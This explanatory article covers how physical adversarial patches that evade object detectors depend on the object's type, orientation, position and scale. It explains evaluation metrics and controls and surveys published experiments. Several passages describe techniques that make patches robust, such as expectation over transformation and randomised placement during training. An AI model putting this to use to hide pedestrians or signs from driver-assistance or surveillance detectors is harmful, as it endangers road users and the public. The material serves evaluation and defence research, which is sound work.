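# How evasion attacks on object detectors depend on the object's type, orientation, position and size

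## Object detectors, evasion attacks and the four things that vary

An object detector is a trained model, now usually a neural network, that locates and names the objects in an image. It takes a photograph or video frame and returns a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "person" or "stop sign". Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and drones act on these lists.

An evasion attack makes a trained model err by changing its input at the time of use. Against detectors, the attacker usually places a printed pattern on or near the object. Researchers have made many such patterns work from one chosen viewpoint. It is much less clear how well a fixed pattern keeps working on another kind of object, or when the object turns or appears elsewhere in the picture or at a different size. One reason is that the pattern's effect is hard to measure, because detectors also miss distant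 or awkwardly turned objects without an attack, and any sheet of paper that covers enough of an object can hide it.

### From an image to a list of boxes

For each of many candidate regions, a detector computes a bounding box (two position coordinates, a height and a width) and a confidence score for every object class in its vocabulary. Some detectors also compute an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection*).

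A confidence threshold then removes every candidate box whose score is too low. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box of a class and deleting the others that overlap it by more than a set amount. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, which runs from 0 to 1. Detectors of the DETR family, which use the transformer architecture, predict their final boxes directly and do not use NMS.

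To hide an object, an attacker only needs to lower its score below the detector's threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an object that scores 0.51 appears in the output and one that scores 0.49 does not. An object that already scores poorly, because it is far away or badly lit, needs a smaller reduction. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) follows convention and uses a threshold of 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for detectors that accept any class name as text. It also tests vision-language models, which write box coordinates as text and have no score to threshold.

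### Kinds of attack

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life cycle in which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion attacks happen while the system is in use and don't change the training data or the model.

An evasion attack on a detector can have several outcomes. A disappearance attack is meant to stop the detector from reporting the object at all. A mislabelling attack leaves a box in place but with the wrong class, and a fabrication attack produces boxes where there is no object. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) adds attacks that only scramble the output and attacks that slow the detector down. Studies do not always distinguish between these outcomes. If a researcher counts every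 frame without a correct "stop sign" box as a success, the total includes both signs the detector missed and signs it labelled "clock".

An attacked detector can fail to report an object correctly in several ways. Liang and colleagues digitally pasted patches onto photographs that each showed one person, then sorted the failures of eleven models into three types. In an omission the model returns no box, in a substitution its box fits the patch instead of the person, and in a displacement the box fits neither. The patch defeated YOLO11s, a small conventional detector, in 78.3% of the images they counted, including 72.8% in which it returned no box. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B failed in 20.1%, but it always returned a box, and nearly all of its failures were displacements. A downstream system can detect a missing box more easily than a misplaced one.

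An adversarial patch is a bounded pattern, computed to mislead a model, that the attacker places on or near the object. Adversarial camouflage covers most or all of the object's surface, so cameras can see it from many sides. To keep either effective when the view changes, attackers commonly use expectation over transformation (EOT), which computes one pattern to work on average over many sampled views.

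An attack's success also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can use them to compute the pattern directly. A black-box attacker, without that knowledge, has to query the model or compute the pattern on a substitute and hope that it transfers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps of the architecture but not the trained weights. White-box results therefore lean towards the worst case for the defender, and most of the figures in this section are white-box.

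### Type, orientation, position and scale

Each of the four variables covers at least two different things.

Type means the object's class and its shape, which can be flat like a road sign, curved like a car door, or flexible like a shirt. Moving a patch from a sign to a person changes both, and usually the object's size as well. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) gives the detector's mean confidence for four objects behind patches of several sizes. With a patch 7 cm square, confidence was 0.003 for a bottle, 0.166 for a person, 0.52 for a plant and 0.86 for a tennis racket. This ranking doesn't isolate the effect of class, because the patch also covers a different share of each object. A 7 cm patch covers most of the width of a bottle but only a small part of a person, and with an 11 cm patch the racket's confidence dropped to 0.088.

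Orientation can refer to the object, the patch or the camera, so success "at 30 degrees" means little unless the reader knows which one turned. Turning a car with a patch on its door about its vertical axis (yaw) brings another side into view and turns the patch with it. Rotating only the patch on the door doesn't change the view of the car. Moving the camera around the car shows the same sides as turning the car would, but against a different background, whereas swivelling the camera on its tripod mostly shifts the car's position in the image. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) has separate controls for the camera's own yaw, pitch and roll; for its azimuth, elevation and distance relative to the object; and for lens settings, including a shift of the image centre.

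Position can mean where the patch is on the object or where the object is in the frame. In a small bench experiment for *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019) stood a green vase behind a sheet of Plexiglas, fixed 2-inch paper squares to the sheet, and ran YOLOv2, an early real-time detector, on 500 frames per condition. With the vase 10 inches behind the sheet, under an LED bulb, the detector found it in 27 frames when their strongest patch lined up with it, and in all 500 when the patch was slightly to the right. The offset also uncovered part of the vase, so these two numbers alone don't show whether the patch's pattern or its covering of the vase caused the missed detections.

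Scale is the most ambiguous of the four because it can mean distance, size in pixels, or the patch's area as a share of the object. If the patch is stuck to the object, moving the camera back shrinks both in pixels but leaves the share unchanged. Enlarging the patch increases both its pixel count and its share. Zooming or resizing the image changes size in pixels but not distance.

Digital studies usually fix the share of the object that the patch covers. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) resizes the patch to 50% of the shorter side of each person's box, with 25% and 75% as variants, and Liang and colleagues also use half the shorter side. If the box is three times as tall as it is wide, a patch at 50% covers about 8% of its area, whatever the person's size in the image. A pattern printed on a real shirt also covers a constant share of the person when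 seen from the front, but tests that fix the share don't show how many pixels the pattern needs.

In Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's experiment, the share of the vase that the 2-inch square hid changed with distance. The camera stayed 5 inches in front of the sheet while the vase moved from 1 to 20 inches behind it. By similar triangles, the square blocked a strip about 2.4 inches wide at the vase's nearest position and 10 inches wide at its farthest. "Distance" in that experiment therefore largely measures how much of the vase the square hid, and the researchers suggest that this covering may explain the results beyond 10 inches.

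### Attack success rate and average precision

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images in which the attack achieves its aim, which studies define differently. Nguyen and colleagues describe one attack that counts as successful only if every box in the image disappears. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), an attack on an object fails if any predicted box overlaps the true one even slightly, but the paper scores whole images, on the grounds that one undetected pedestrian is enough to be dangerous. *DisPatch* (2025), a paper on defences, uses a rule from the APRICOT benchmark under which an attack succeeds only if the detector places a false box on the patch, with a confidence above 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1. Under this rule, making a person undetectable would not count as a success without such a box.

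The required overlap can affect the measured failure rate as much as the attack does. Liang and colleagues count a person as found if a predicted box overlaps the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5. When they raised this threshold to 0.9, the failure rate of Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 20.1% to 95.6% with the same patch and images. The failure rate of PaliGemma 2-3B, whose failures were mostly omissions, rose only from 55.2% to 68.6%. Winter and colleagues conclude that success rates from different papers cannot be compared directly, which seems right.

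Average precision (AP) does not require choosing a single confidence threshold. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under that curve for one class. Studies define mAP differently. Winter and colleagues average AP over classes, while Nguyen and colleagues average it over several IoU thresholds. AP loss is the clean AP minus the AP under attack. Nguyen and colleagues divide this loss by the clean AP to make it easier to compare detectors whose clean APs differ.

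AP is an imperfect measure of evasion because it depends on how the boxes rank by score, not on whether their scores exceed a particular threshold. A patch could lower every person's score from 0.8 to 0.4 and barely change AP, provided that false boxes score lower still, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would miss every person. False boxes can also lower AP while every real object remains detected. Finally, AP averages over everything in the test set. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* places its patch on persons with a probability of one half, so its AP mixes patched and unpatched people.

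### Attack gain, with a worked example

Yuan and Zhang subtract the failures that happen anyway. They compute ASR within a narrow range of distances and angles, then the failure rate in the same range without the patch, and call the difference attack gain:

attack gain = failure rate with the patch − failure rate without it

They need this to map a patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions under which the patch succeeds. In a difficult view, the detector can miss the object even without a patch, and that miss can be mistaken for a successful attack.

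Take an invented case. A researcher films a patched object and the same object without its patch, 100 frames each, at two distances.

| Distance | Missed with patch | Missed without patch | Attack gain | Lost among frames otherwise detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 30 | 2 | 28 points | 28 of 98 (29%) |
| 30 m | 55 | 40 | 15 points | 15 of 60 (25%) |

The patch's attack success rate (ASR) rises with distance, from 30% to 55%, but its attack gain falls from 28 to 15 points because most of the misses at 30 m would have happened without the patch.

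The last column, however, shows that at 30 m the patch still suppressed a quarter of the 60 detections made without it, not much below its share at 5 m. This assumes that every frame missed without the patch is also missed with it. Gain measures how many extra misses the patch causes in practice, while the conditional figure is closer to a measure of how strong the pattern still is. With only a hundred frames, the standard error on the 15-point gain would be about 7 points even if the frames were independent. Successive video frames are far from independent, and many of Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's counts are exactly 0 or 500, as one would expect from 500 near-copies of one picture.

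### The controls a fair test needs

A test should first measure how often the detector finds the unpatched object under the same conditions. At 1 inch behind the Plexiglas, under the LED bulb, YOLOv2 missed the bare vase in all 500 frames, so a patch that had no effect would have scored a perfect attack success rate (ASR). With a square of blank white paper added, YOLOv2 detected the vase in all 500 frames. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's score averages the detection rate without the patch minus the rate with it, so it is −1 for that condition.

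The second control is a plain or random patch of the same size in the same place. HEART's *How To Simulate Patch Attacks*, a guide to software for testing vision models, warns that a patch can work simply by covering its target. Attack gain alone does not remove this effect, because it compares the patched object with an uncovered one. In the bench tests, blank paper scored 0.241 across all conditions. One of the three computed patches scored only 0.135, and the best scored 0.536.

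The published counts give the best patch an average of 0.73 and the blank paper 0.67 over the three longer distances, where the square hid most of the vase. Over the two shorter distances, the averages are 0.24 and −0.41. So at long range nearly all of the apparent attack came from the paper covering the vase, and the computed pattern made a large difference only at short range.

Covering part of the object does not fully explain why patches work, though. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), researchers photographed people with printed posters and compared the computed patterns with a white poster, a Seurat painting and one of their own patches held upside down. The comparison posters were much less effective at preventing detection. The upside-down patch is the most informative comparison because it has the same colours, textures and area as the upright one. *Breaking the Illusion*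 uses random noise as its control and accepts a result only if the detector's confidence in the object behind the noise is at least 0.3 higher than behind the adversarial patch. At 16 cm it gives no value for the plant or the bottle, because too little of either was visible.

There is less agreement on how to account for the plain patch when calculating a score. Liang and colleagues argue that raw ASR overstates the effect of a pattern, and that subtracting the failures caused by the plain patch can understate it when that patch already hides many objects. Suppose a grey square hides 50 objects in 100 and the adversarial patch hides those and 30 more. Subtraction gives 30 points, but the pattern hid 30 of the 50 objects that the grey square left detectable, or 60%. Their conditional ASR is this second figure. They keep only the images in which the model still finds the person behind a grey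 square, and report the share of those in which the adversarial patch makes the model fail. Each model is therefore scored on a different set of images. On street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, InternVL3-2B found the person behind the grey square in only 305 of 999 images, so its score there is based on only the easier third of the set.

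## What camera geometry and the attack's own training predict

Camera geometry determines a patch's size and shape in the image, so a researcher can predict part of the effect of distance and angle before testing. The rest depends on how the detector processes the image and on which views the attacker used to compute the pattern.

### The patch's size in the image

The pinhole model treats a camera's lens as a single point through which all the light passes. A point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of it lands f × X / Z pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length expressed in pixels. For a flat patch that faces the camera, this gives

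width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance

Turning the patch about its vertical axis (yaw) makes it look narrower, an effect called foreshortening:

width when turned = width when facing the camera × cos(yaw)

The height stays the same, so the patch footprint (the number of image pixels the patch occupies) shrinks by the same factor as the width.

This example assumes a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a square sign 0.75 m wide, with a square patch covering 20% of the sign's area. The patch is 0.75 × √0.2, or about 0.335 m, wide. Many detectors shrink the frame before processing it, so the last column assumes that the detector reduces a frame 1,920 pixels wide to 640.

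| Distance | Sign width | Patch width | Patch footprint | Patch width at 60° yaw | Patch width facing the camera, after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 150 px | 67 px | 4,500 px | 34 px | 22 px |
| 10 m | 75 px | 34 px | 1,125 px | 17 px | 11 px |
| 20 m | 38 px | 17 px | 281 px | 8 px | 6 px |
| 40 m | 19 px | 8 px | 70 px | 4 px | 3 px |

Doubling the distance reduces the patch's footprint in the image by three quarters. Yaw narrows the patch slowly at first, by 6% at 20° and 23% at 40°, then by 50% at 60° and 83% at 80°. The cosine formula is an approximation, because the near edge of a turned patch looks slightly taller than the far edge. At 5 m and 60° the two edges are about 69 and 65 pixels tall, but at 40 m the difference is under 1%.

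A patch that covers 20% of a flat sign covers 20% of it at any yaw, because the patch and the sign narrow together. On a car, the patch's share changes with yaw. Seen side-on from far away, a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide has a silhouette 4.5 m wide, and a patch 1 m wide on its door takes up 22% of that width. After a 60° turn, the patch has an apparent width of 0.5 m, but the silhouette now includes the front or the rear and is still about 3.8 m wide, so the patch's share drops to 13%. At 90°, the door is out of view.

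### What sampling removes

Each pixel in the example covers 5 mm of the sign at 5 m and 4 cm at 40 m. A camera needs at least two pixels to record one light stripe and one dark stripe, so at 40 m it can record only about four such pairs across the patch's width. After the detector shrinks the frame, only one or two pairs remain. If the attacker computed the pattern on a 300-by-300 grid, each camera pixel averages over about 20 cells at 5 m and nearly 1,300 at 40 m.

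Real cameras blur the pattern further. *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an optical filter in front of the sensor that spreads the light slightly to prevent aliasing, in which detail too fine for the sensor shows up as false, coarser stripes. Each sensor element then averages the light that falls on it. The air also scatters light, which shifts a distant object's colours towards the colour of the sky. The camera's software may then sharpen the picture or change its contrast.

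Distance harms an attack more if the pattern relies on fine detail. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) compares an original patch with two altered copies. Adding the same value to every colour channel left the success rate almost unchanged, while blurring the texture lowered it markedly. The effect of blurring suggests that success falls steeply with distance, at least for patches that the attacker computed without accounting for distance.

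Some patterns hold up better than others when their size changes, though. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020), Fendley, Lennon and colleagues computed patches against an image classifier, a model that gives the whole picture one label. Patches computed at large sizes worked better when shrunk than patches computed at small sizes did when enlarged. The researchers think a higher resolution makes the computation rely less on individual pixels and more on shapes that survive shrinking. Cheng and colleagues found a trade-off between performance at short range and at long range. They conjecture that the coarse shapes that work best up close differ from those that work best far away, where only coarse shapes remain.

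### How a detector handles large and small objects

A convolutional detector turns the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that describe the picture's content at each place. Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, introduced an arrangement with several maps of different fineness. One cell corresponds to a step of 4 pixels in the finest map and 32 in the coarsest. For a candidate box of width w and height h, a rule picks the map:

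k = 4 + log₂(√(w × h) / 224), rounded down

Map 2 is the finest and map 5 the coarsest, so small objects go to fine maps and large objects to coarse ones.

If the detector doesn't resize the frame, this rule assigns the example's sign to map 3 between about 3.3 and 6.7 m and to map 2 beyond that. At 10 m, the same patch would be 34 pixels wide on either the sign or the back of a truck 2.5 m square. But the detector would detect the sign from map 2, where the patch spans about eight cells, and the truck from map 4, where it spans about two. The type of object can therefore change a patch's effect even when the patch looks the same in the image.

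The change from one map to the next is probably gradual. *You Should Look at All Objects* (2022) gives equations showing that such networks add an enlarged copy of each coarse map to the next finer one. Lin and colleagues also use the same final prediction layers on every map. A pattern that misleads the detector on one map therefore has some chance of misleading it on another.

Small objects are harder to detect even without a patch. The first stage of Lin and colleagues' detector compares the image with template boxes, the smallest of which have an area of 32 × 32 pixels. A sign 19 pixels wide can overlap one of these with an IoU of at most 0.34. So at 40 m, even an unpatched sign is near the lower end of the sizes this detector handles well. Geometry predicts a weaker pattern at that distance, but it doesn't determine whether the raw attack success rate will rise or fall.

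A detector can also produce several overlapping boxes for one object. Faster R-CNN, for example, first proposes regions and then classifies them. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) point out in *ShapeShifter* that an attack on this detector has to mislead the classifier in all the regions that cover the object. These regions differ in size and proportions, so the same pattern fills a different share of each.

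### Influence from outside the object

The receptive field of a feature is the part of the input image that can influence it. This field grows from layer to layer, so a detector's score for a sign also depends on pixels around the sign. A patch beside an object can therefore change the detection without covering any of it.

The influence of a patch or trigger should fade as it moves away from the object. In *Breaking the Illusion*, a digitally placed patch stopped working about 400 pixels from the edge of the object's box. *SwitchPatch* (2025) tests an attack on stop signs that depends on a separate trigger near the sign. Against YOLOv5, a common real-time detector, the success rate with the trigger dropped from 95.5% to 51.5% as the trigger moved away, and the trigger's influence became negligible beyond 30 cm. The paper suggests that this happens because the detector has a limited receptive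 field and because the attack was computed using a small range of trigger positions.

These two causes should have different effects as the camera's distance from the sign changes. A receptive field has a fixed size in input pixels. In the sign example, 400 pixels span 2 m at a distance of 5 m and 16 m at 40 m, so a limit set by the receptive field should allow wider gaps, in metres, at longer range. A limit set by the attacker's sampled positions should stay roughly constant relative to the size of the sign. A test of this difference would need to keep the trigger the same size in the image, since the trigger also shrinks with distance.

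Transformers combine information through attention, in which each part of the image draws on other parts with weights that the network computes from their content. Attention has no fixed range, so a patch far from an object could have more influence on a transformer than on a convolutional network. But some detectors restrict attention to a few selected points, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how far a patch's influence reaches.

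### The objective behind a robust pattern

At a time when researchers disagreed about whether such attacks could survive a change of viewpoint at all, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT). Their targets were image classifiers. For a patch meant to make a detector miss an object, the objective becomes

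p* = the pattern p that minimises E[ S( A( t(p), x ) ) ], with x drawn from X and t drawn from T

Here x is a background image from a collection X, and t is a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size, from a distribution T that the attacker chooses. A places the transformed patch in the image, S is the detector's score for the object, and E is the average over draws of x and t. The attacker looks for the pattern that gives the lowest average score over the sampled scenes and views. At each step, the attacker estimates this average from a fresh sample of views and adjusts the pattern slightly.

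An average success rate doesn't show how success varies with angle. A pattern that succeeds in 60% of the sampled views may work 60% of the time at every angle, or always at some angles and never at others. The score used in training also affects how evenly a pattern works. Athalye and colleagues maximise the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label they want. The logarithm heavily penalises views in which that probability is close to zero, so it favours patterns that work fairly evenly. Fendley and colleagues use the probability itself, which tolerates complete failure in some views if others make up for it.

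### Breadth against peak strength

The best pattern for a single view works at least as well from that view as a pattern chosen for its average performance over many views. The broader pattern can match all the specialised ones only if the same pattern is best from every view. Attackers who prepare for more conditions should therefore expect their attack to be somewhat weaker in the easiest one. This argument assumes that the optimisation finds the best pattern each time and that the test images resemble the training images. Neither is certain in practice, and training on varied views may even improve the attack at the central view.

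Fendley and colleagues found this trade-off with rotation within the picture plane (roll). Patches computed over a wider range of angles had lower peak effectiveness but higher average effectiveness. They suggest this happens because a detail of the pattern that helps at one angle can weaken the patch at another.

Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) ran a similar experiment, again on a classifier, in *Patch Attack Invariance*. They computed patches to produce 15 different wrong labels and grouped the labels by how easily the attack produced them. For the five labels in the middle group, patches computed without rotation nearly always succeeded when upright but failed almost as soon as they were turned. Their success rate averaged 0.06 over the full circle. Patches computed with rotations over the full circle averaged 0.49 and stayed between about 0.4 and 0.8 at every angle.

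For the five easiest labels, the same change raised the average from 0.08 to 0.81. It had little effect on the five hardest, where no average exceeded 0.04. Lennon and colleagues' results mostly agree with those of the earlier study, since both show a higher average and a lower peak for roll, although they present their finding that wider ranges generally help as a contrast. These attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, which is a different task from hiding an object, so the size of the tradeoff between average and peak may not carry over to detectors.

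Athalye and colleagues add that a wider distribution generally requires a larger change to the object. Their attacks alter the colours of the whole object, so a larger change is more visible. A printed patch can already use any printable colour, so a wider distribution would instead require a larger patch.

### Outside the sampled range

The EOT objective has no term for views that the attacker didn't sample. A pattern may keep working a little beyond the sampled range, because similar images tend to produce similar scores, but Athalye and colleagues say that their method gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution.

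An attack's training can sample a wide range of one variable and a narrow range of another. For their simulated three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation but varied the camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. Across 200 such objects, the classifier gave the intended wrong label in an average of 83.4% of test views, which were drawn from the same distribution as the views used to compute the patterns. This result is good evidence of robustness to rotation but very little evidence of robustness to larger changes in distance, such as the eightfold change in the sign example.

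A patch simulated at a given distance during training may look different from a real patch photographed at that distance. Cheng and colleagues note that attackers usually simulate a distant patch only by shrinking it, and that the result looks less like a photograph of the printed patch as the distance grows. An attack whose nominal training range includes 40 m may therefore not have been trained on realistic images of the patch at 40 m.

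### Predictions to test

The predictions below concern attack gain. They assume one fixed, flat patch and a detector that finds the unpatched object reliably.

| What changes | Prediction | Can geometry alone make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, through distance | Gain drops as the footprint shrinks. A longer focal length that restores the footprint should restore most of the gain. | Only the footprint. The size at which the pattern stops working depends on the pattern and the detector. |
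| Yaw | Gain changes little up to about 40°, then drops quickly, and is about the same for left and right turns on a flat sign. | Mostly. The exact cutoff also depends on the sampled angles. |
| Roll | Gain drops outside the range of angles used to compute the patch. | No. The footprint stays the same at every roll angle. |
| Position of the object in the frame | Gain stays about the same at equal depth, except near the edges, where lenses distort and the frame cuts objects off. | Partly. It also requires the network to treat all parts of the frame alike. |
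| Position of the patch relative to the object | Gain drops as the patch moves away from the object. | No. The reach depends on the network and on the sampled positions. |
| Type of object | Gain drops if the same patch covers a smaller share of the new object or curves out of view. | Only for size and shape. Geometry makes no prediction about class. |

The largest gap in these predictions is the effect of the object's class. If two objects have the same size and shape, and the same patch covers the same part of each, geometry predicts identical images of the patch. But the detector computes a separate score for each class, and a pattern that lowers the score for "person" may not lower the score for "truck". Some detectors also compute an objectness score shared by all classes, and a pattern that lowers that score should transfer better between classes. Detectors also find some classes better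 than others when the objects are small. Chen and colleagues noticed that their detector could recognise small kites but not small trucks, and thought that its training photographs might be the reason.

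## Patches pasted into photographs, with one factor changed at a time

A researcher can paste a patch into a photograph at any angle, size or position without changing any other pixel, which no test with a real camera allows. Pasting is also easy to repeat on thousands of images. This makes it a good way to check the predictions from geometry one at a time, although it leaves out most of what happens to a pattern between the printer and the camera's sensor.

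### Yaw, roll and distance on a classifier

Lennon and colleagues ran the most systematic test of angle and distance, but they attacked a classifier rather than a detector. They used ResNet-50, a widely used classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Lee and Kolter (2019) point out in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that an attack on a classifier can succeed by adding something that the classifier recognises with high confidence and that outweighs everything else in view. A detector can report both the patch and the object behind it, so an attack that fools a classifier may not fool a detector.

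Lennon and colleagues grouped their 15 target labels, such as "mailbox", into easy, middle and hard. These are the labels the attacker wants the classifier to output, not the types of object attacked, so the experiment doesn't compare object types.

They trained each patch on 200 batches of 32 photographs and tested it on 320 others at every pose. For each pose they calculated how a simulated camera with a 60° field of view would see the flat patch, warped the pattern to match and inserted it at a random place in the photograph. Their metric, mean attack success over transformations (mAST), averages the success rate over a range of poses and then over the target labels:

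mAST = average over labels c of [ 1 / (β − α) × ∫ S_c(φ) dφ ], with φ running from α to β

Here φ is the pose (for example, the yaw angle), α and β are the ends of the tested range, and S_c(φ) is the share of test images in which the patch for label c produces that label at pose φ. A patch that always works scores 1.

| Pose varied | Range in training | Five easiest labels | Five middle labels | Five hardest labels |
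|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 0° only | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Yaw | ±20° | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Yaw | ±40° | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Yaw | ±60° | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Roll | 0° only | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Roll | ±45° | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Roll | ±90° | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Roll | ±180° | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Distance | 7 only | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Distance | 6 to 8 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
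| Distance | 5 to 9 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Distance | 4 to 10 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

For the easiest labels, wider training raised mAST by far the most for roll. But mAST depends on the range tested, so this doesn't show that roll is the easiest variable to master. The yaw test covered 180°, and success dropped steeply at about 60° and reached zero by 70° in almost every case. A patch that always worked up to 60° on either side and never beyond would score 120/180, or 0.67, and one with a cutoff at 70° would score 0.78. The best yaw score, 0.52, is therefore most of what a flat patch could have achieved.

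The same arithmetic converts the yaw scores to angles. A patch that always worked up to 31° on either side and never further would score 0.34, and one that worked up to 47° would score 0.52. The geometric prediction was little loss up to about 40° and then a quick drop, which fits the patches with broad training. Patches trained without any turned views stopped working at smaller angles, presumably because their patterns relied on details that even mild foreshortening disturbs.

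Training at distances of 6 to 8 arbitrary units, instead of exactly 7, raised the score for the easiest labels by 0.22. Widening the range further to 4 to 10 added only 0.14. Even within the training range, patches worked better when they were closer. Lennon and colleagues offer three possible reasons, which their experiment cannot separate: a larger patch shows more detail, takes up more of the picture and covers more of the real object.

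The choice of label mattered more than any of the training ranges, none of which lifted the five hardest labels above 0.20. Fendley and colleagues computed patches for 100 randomly chosen labels, tested them on 512 images, and also found that the results depended strongly on the label. A disappearance attack, which needs no particular label, may avoid this variation. Requiring a particular label does make the patch's effect easier to measure. A classifier with 1,000 possible answers would rarely output "mailbox" without the patch, so the raw success rate is close to the attack gain.

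Lennon and colleagues also varied yaw and roll together, on a grid of 21 by 21 poses. Each angle seemed to have much the same effect as it did alone, with few signs of interaction. This helps justify testing one factor at a time, but they did not combine yaw with distance. An interaction seems more likely there, because both shrink the area the patch covers in the image. A nearby patch that covers more pixels than it needs can lose half its width and still work, whereas a distant one may not.

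### Rotation in front of a detector

*Breaking the Illusion* gives some idea of whether these results carry over to detectors. In one test, it ran YOLOv3, a successor to YOLOv2, on a photograph of household objects with a patch pasted in. The patch was a quarter as wide as the image and covered none of the objects. It kept lowering mAP when tilted by up to about 40° out of the picture plane, but lost its effect beyond about 20° of roll. A printed copy in the real scene had similar limits and a weaker effect overall. The low tolerance for roll is a little surprising, because the patch's training had included rotation. However, the test covered only one scene and one pattern.

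The researchers then rotated a smaller printed patch in front of single objects and recorded YOLOv5's confidence. For a bottle, confidence was 0.67 without a patch and zero with the patch at every roll angle from −60° to 60°. When they tilted the patch 60° out of the picture plane, the bottle's confidence recovered to between 0.37 and 0.71, depending on the axis and direction. For a picture of a person, roll did weaken the attack, and confidence rose from 0.19 behind the upright patch to about 0.5 at 30° of roll.

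The difference probably comes from how much of the object the patch covers. A 60° tilt halves the patch's area in the image, while roll leaves it unchanged. If the patch hides the bottle from the detector mainly by blocking it from view, tilt should have a large effect and roll should have none. The person is much larger than the patch, so hiding the person depends more on the pattern, which roll disturbs. The researchers did not repeat the rotations with a plain square, which would have shown whether this explanation is correct.

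### Resizing the whole picture

Lennon and colleagues changed the patch's size relative to the picture. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, resized the whole picture instead, so the pattern and the object grew or shrank together. Their attacks make faint changes to pixels all over the image rather than adding a patch. One of them, computed for YOLOv3 at 416 × 416 pixels, reduced mAP from 83.4% to 0.6% at that size.

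| Size of the picture | mAP without the attack | mAP with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 352 × 352 | 82.7% | 25.3% |
| 384 × 384 | 83.3% | 14.9% |
| 416 × 416 | 83.4% | 0.6% |
| 448 × 448 | 83.6% | 11.0% |
| 480 × 480 | 83.7% | 12.2% |

Accuracy without the attack barely changed, so almost all of the recovery came from damage to the attack. Shrinking the image damaged the attack more than enlarging it did, which Chow and colleagues attribute to the loss of fine detail. A bold printed pattern should survive resizing better than such faint changes. Even so, changing the width by only 8% restored 10 to 15 points of mAP.

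### The position of the patch in the frame

Since the early patch attacks on detectors, researchers have tested whether a patch works equally well anywhere in the frame. In one version of its attack, *DPatch* (2018) moved a 40 × 40 pixel patch to random positions during training so that the attack would not depend on location.

For classifiers, position seems to matter little on average. Fendley and colleagues placed patches at random, on the part of the picture that most influenced the classifier's answer, or on the part that influenced it least. Patches trained at random positions worked almost equally well wherever they were placed. Placing them on the most influential part brought a slight gain that was not statistically significant.

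A detector gave a much less forgiving result when the training position never varied. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, attacked YOLOv3 with patches of 100 × 100 pixels in photographs of 416 × 416, or 5.8% of the area. The photographs came from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and the aim was to make every object in the picture disappear. They define success as

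ASR = average over images of max( 0, 1 − boxes with the adversarial patch / boxes with a white patch )

The white patch is put in the same place as the adversarial one to control for the effect of covering part of the image. However, the formula counts boxes without matching them to real objects, so a false box would cancel out one hidden object.

A patch trained at the centre of the image succeeded 95% of the time when it stayed there. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues moved it slightly, even by one pixel, the success rate dropped to about 18%. The patch's size and shape stayed the same, so they cannot explain the drop. A likely cause is that the network samples the image on a grid at each stage, and training had fitted the pattern to exactly how its pixels fell on that grid.

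They tried two remedies. The first let the patch appear anywhere within a window that started at the centre and grew during training. The second let it appear anywhere in the picture from the start.

| Placement in training | Same position throughout a batch | Position varies within a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the centre | 18.2% | not applicable |
| Growing window | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Random | 72.1% | 73.5% |

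The growing window did much better than the fixed position but no better than plain random placement, and it took just as long to compute. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also recommend varying the position within each batch of training images. The table supports this only weakly, because the gains are 0.9 and 1.4 points, while the success rate varied by up to 3.75 points when they repeated one run ten times with different random starting values.

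These results also show a trade-off between breadth and peak strength on a detector. Random placement reached 72% to 74% across the frame, compared with 95% at a single spot. Only someone who edits image files can exploit that single spot, because a patch filmed by a street camera doesn't stay at exactly the same pixels.

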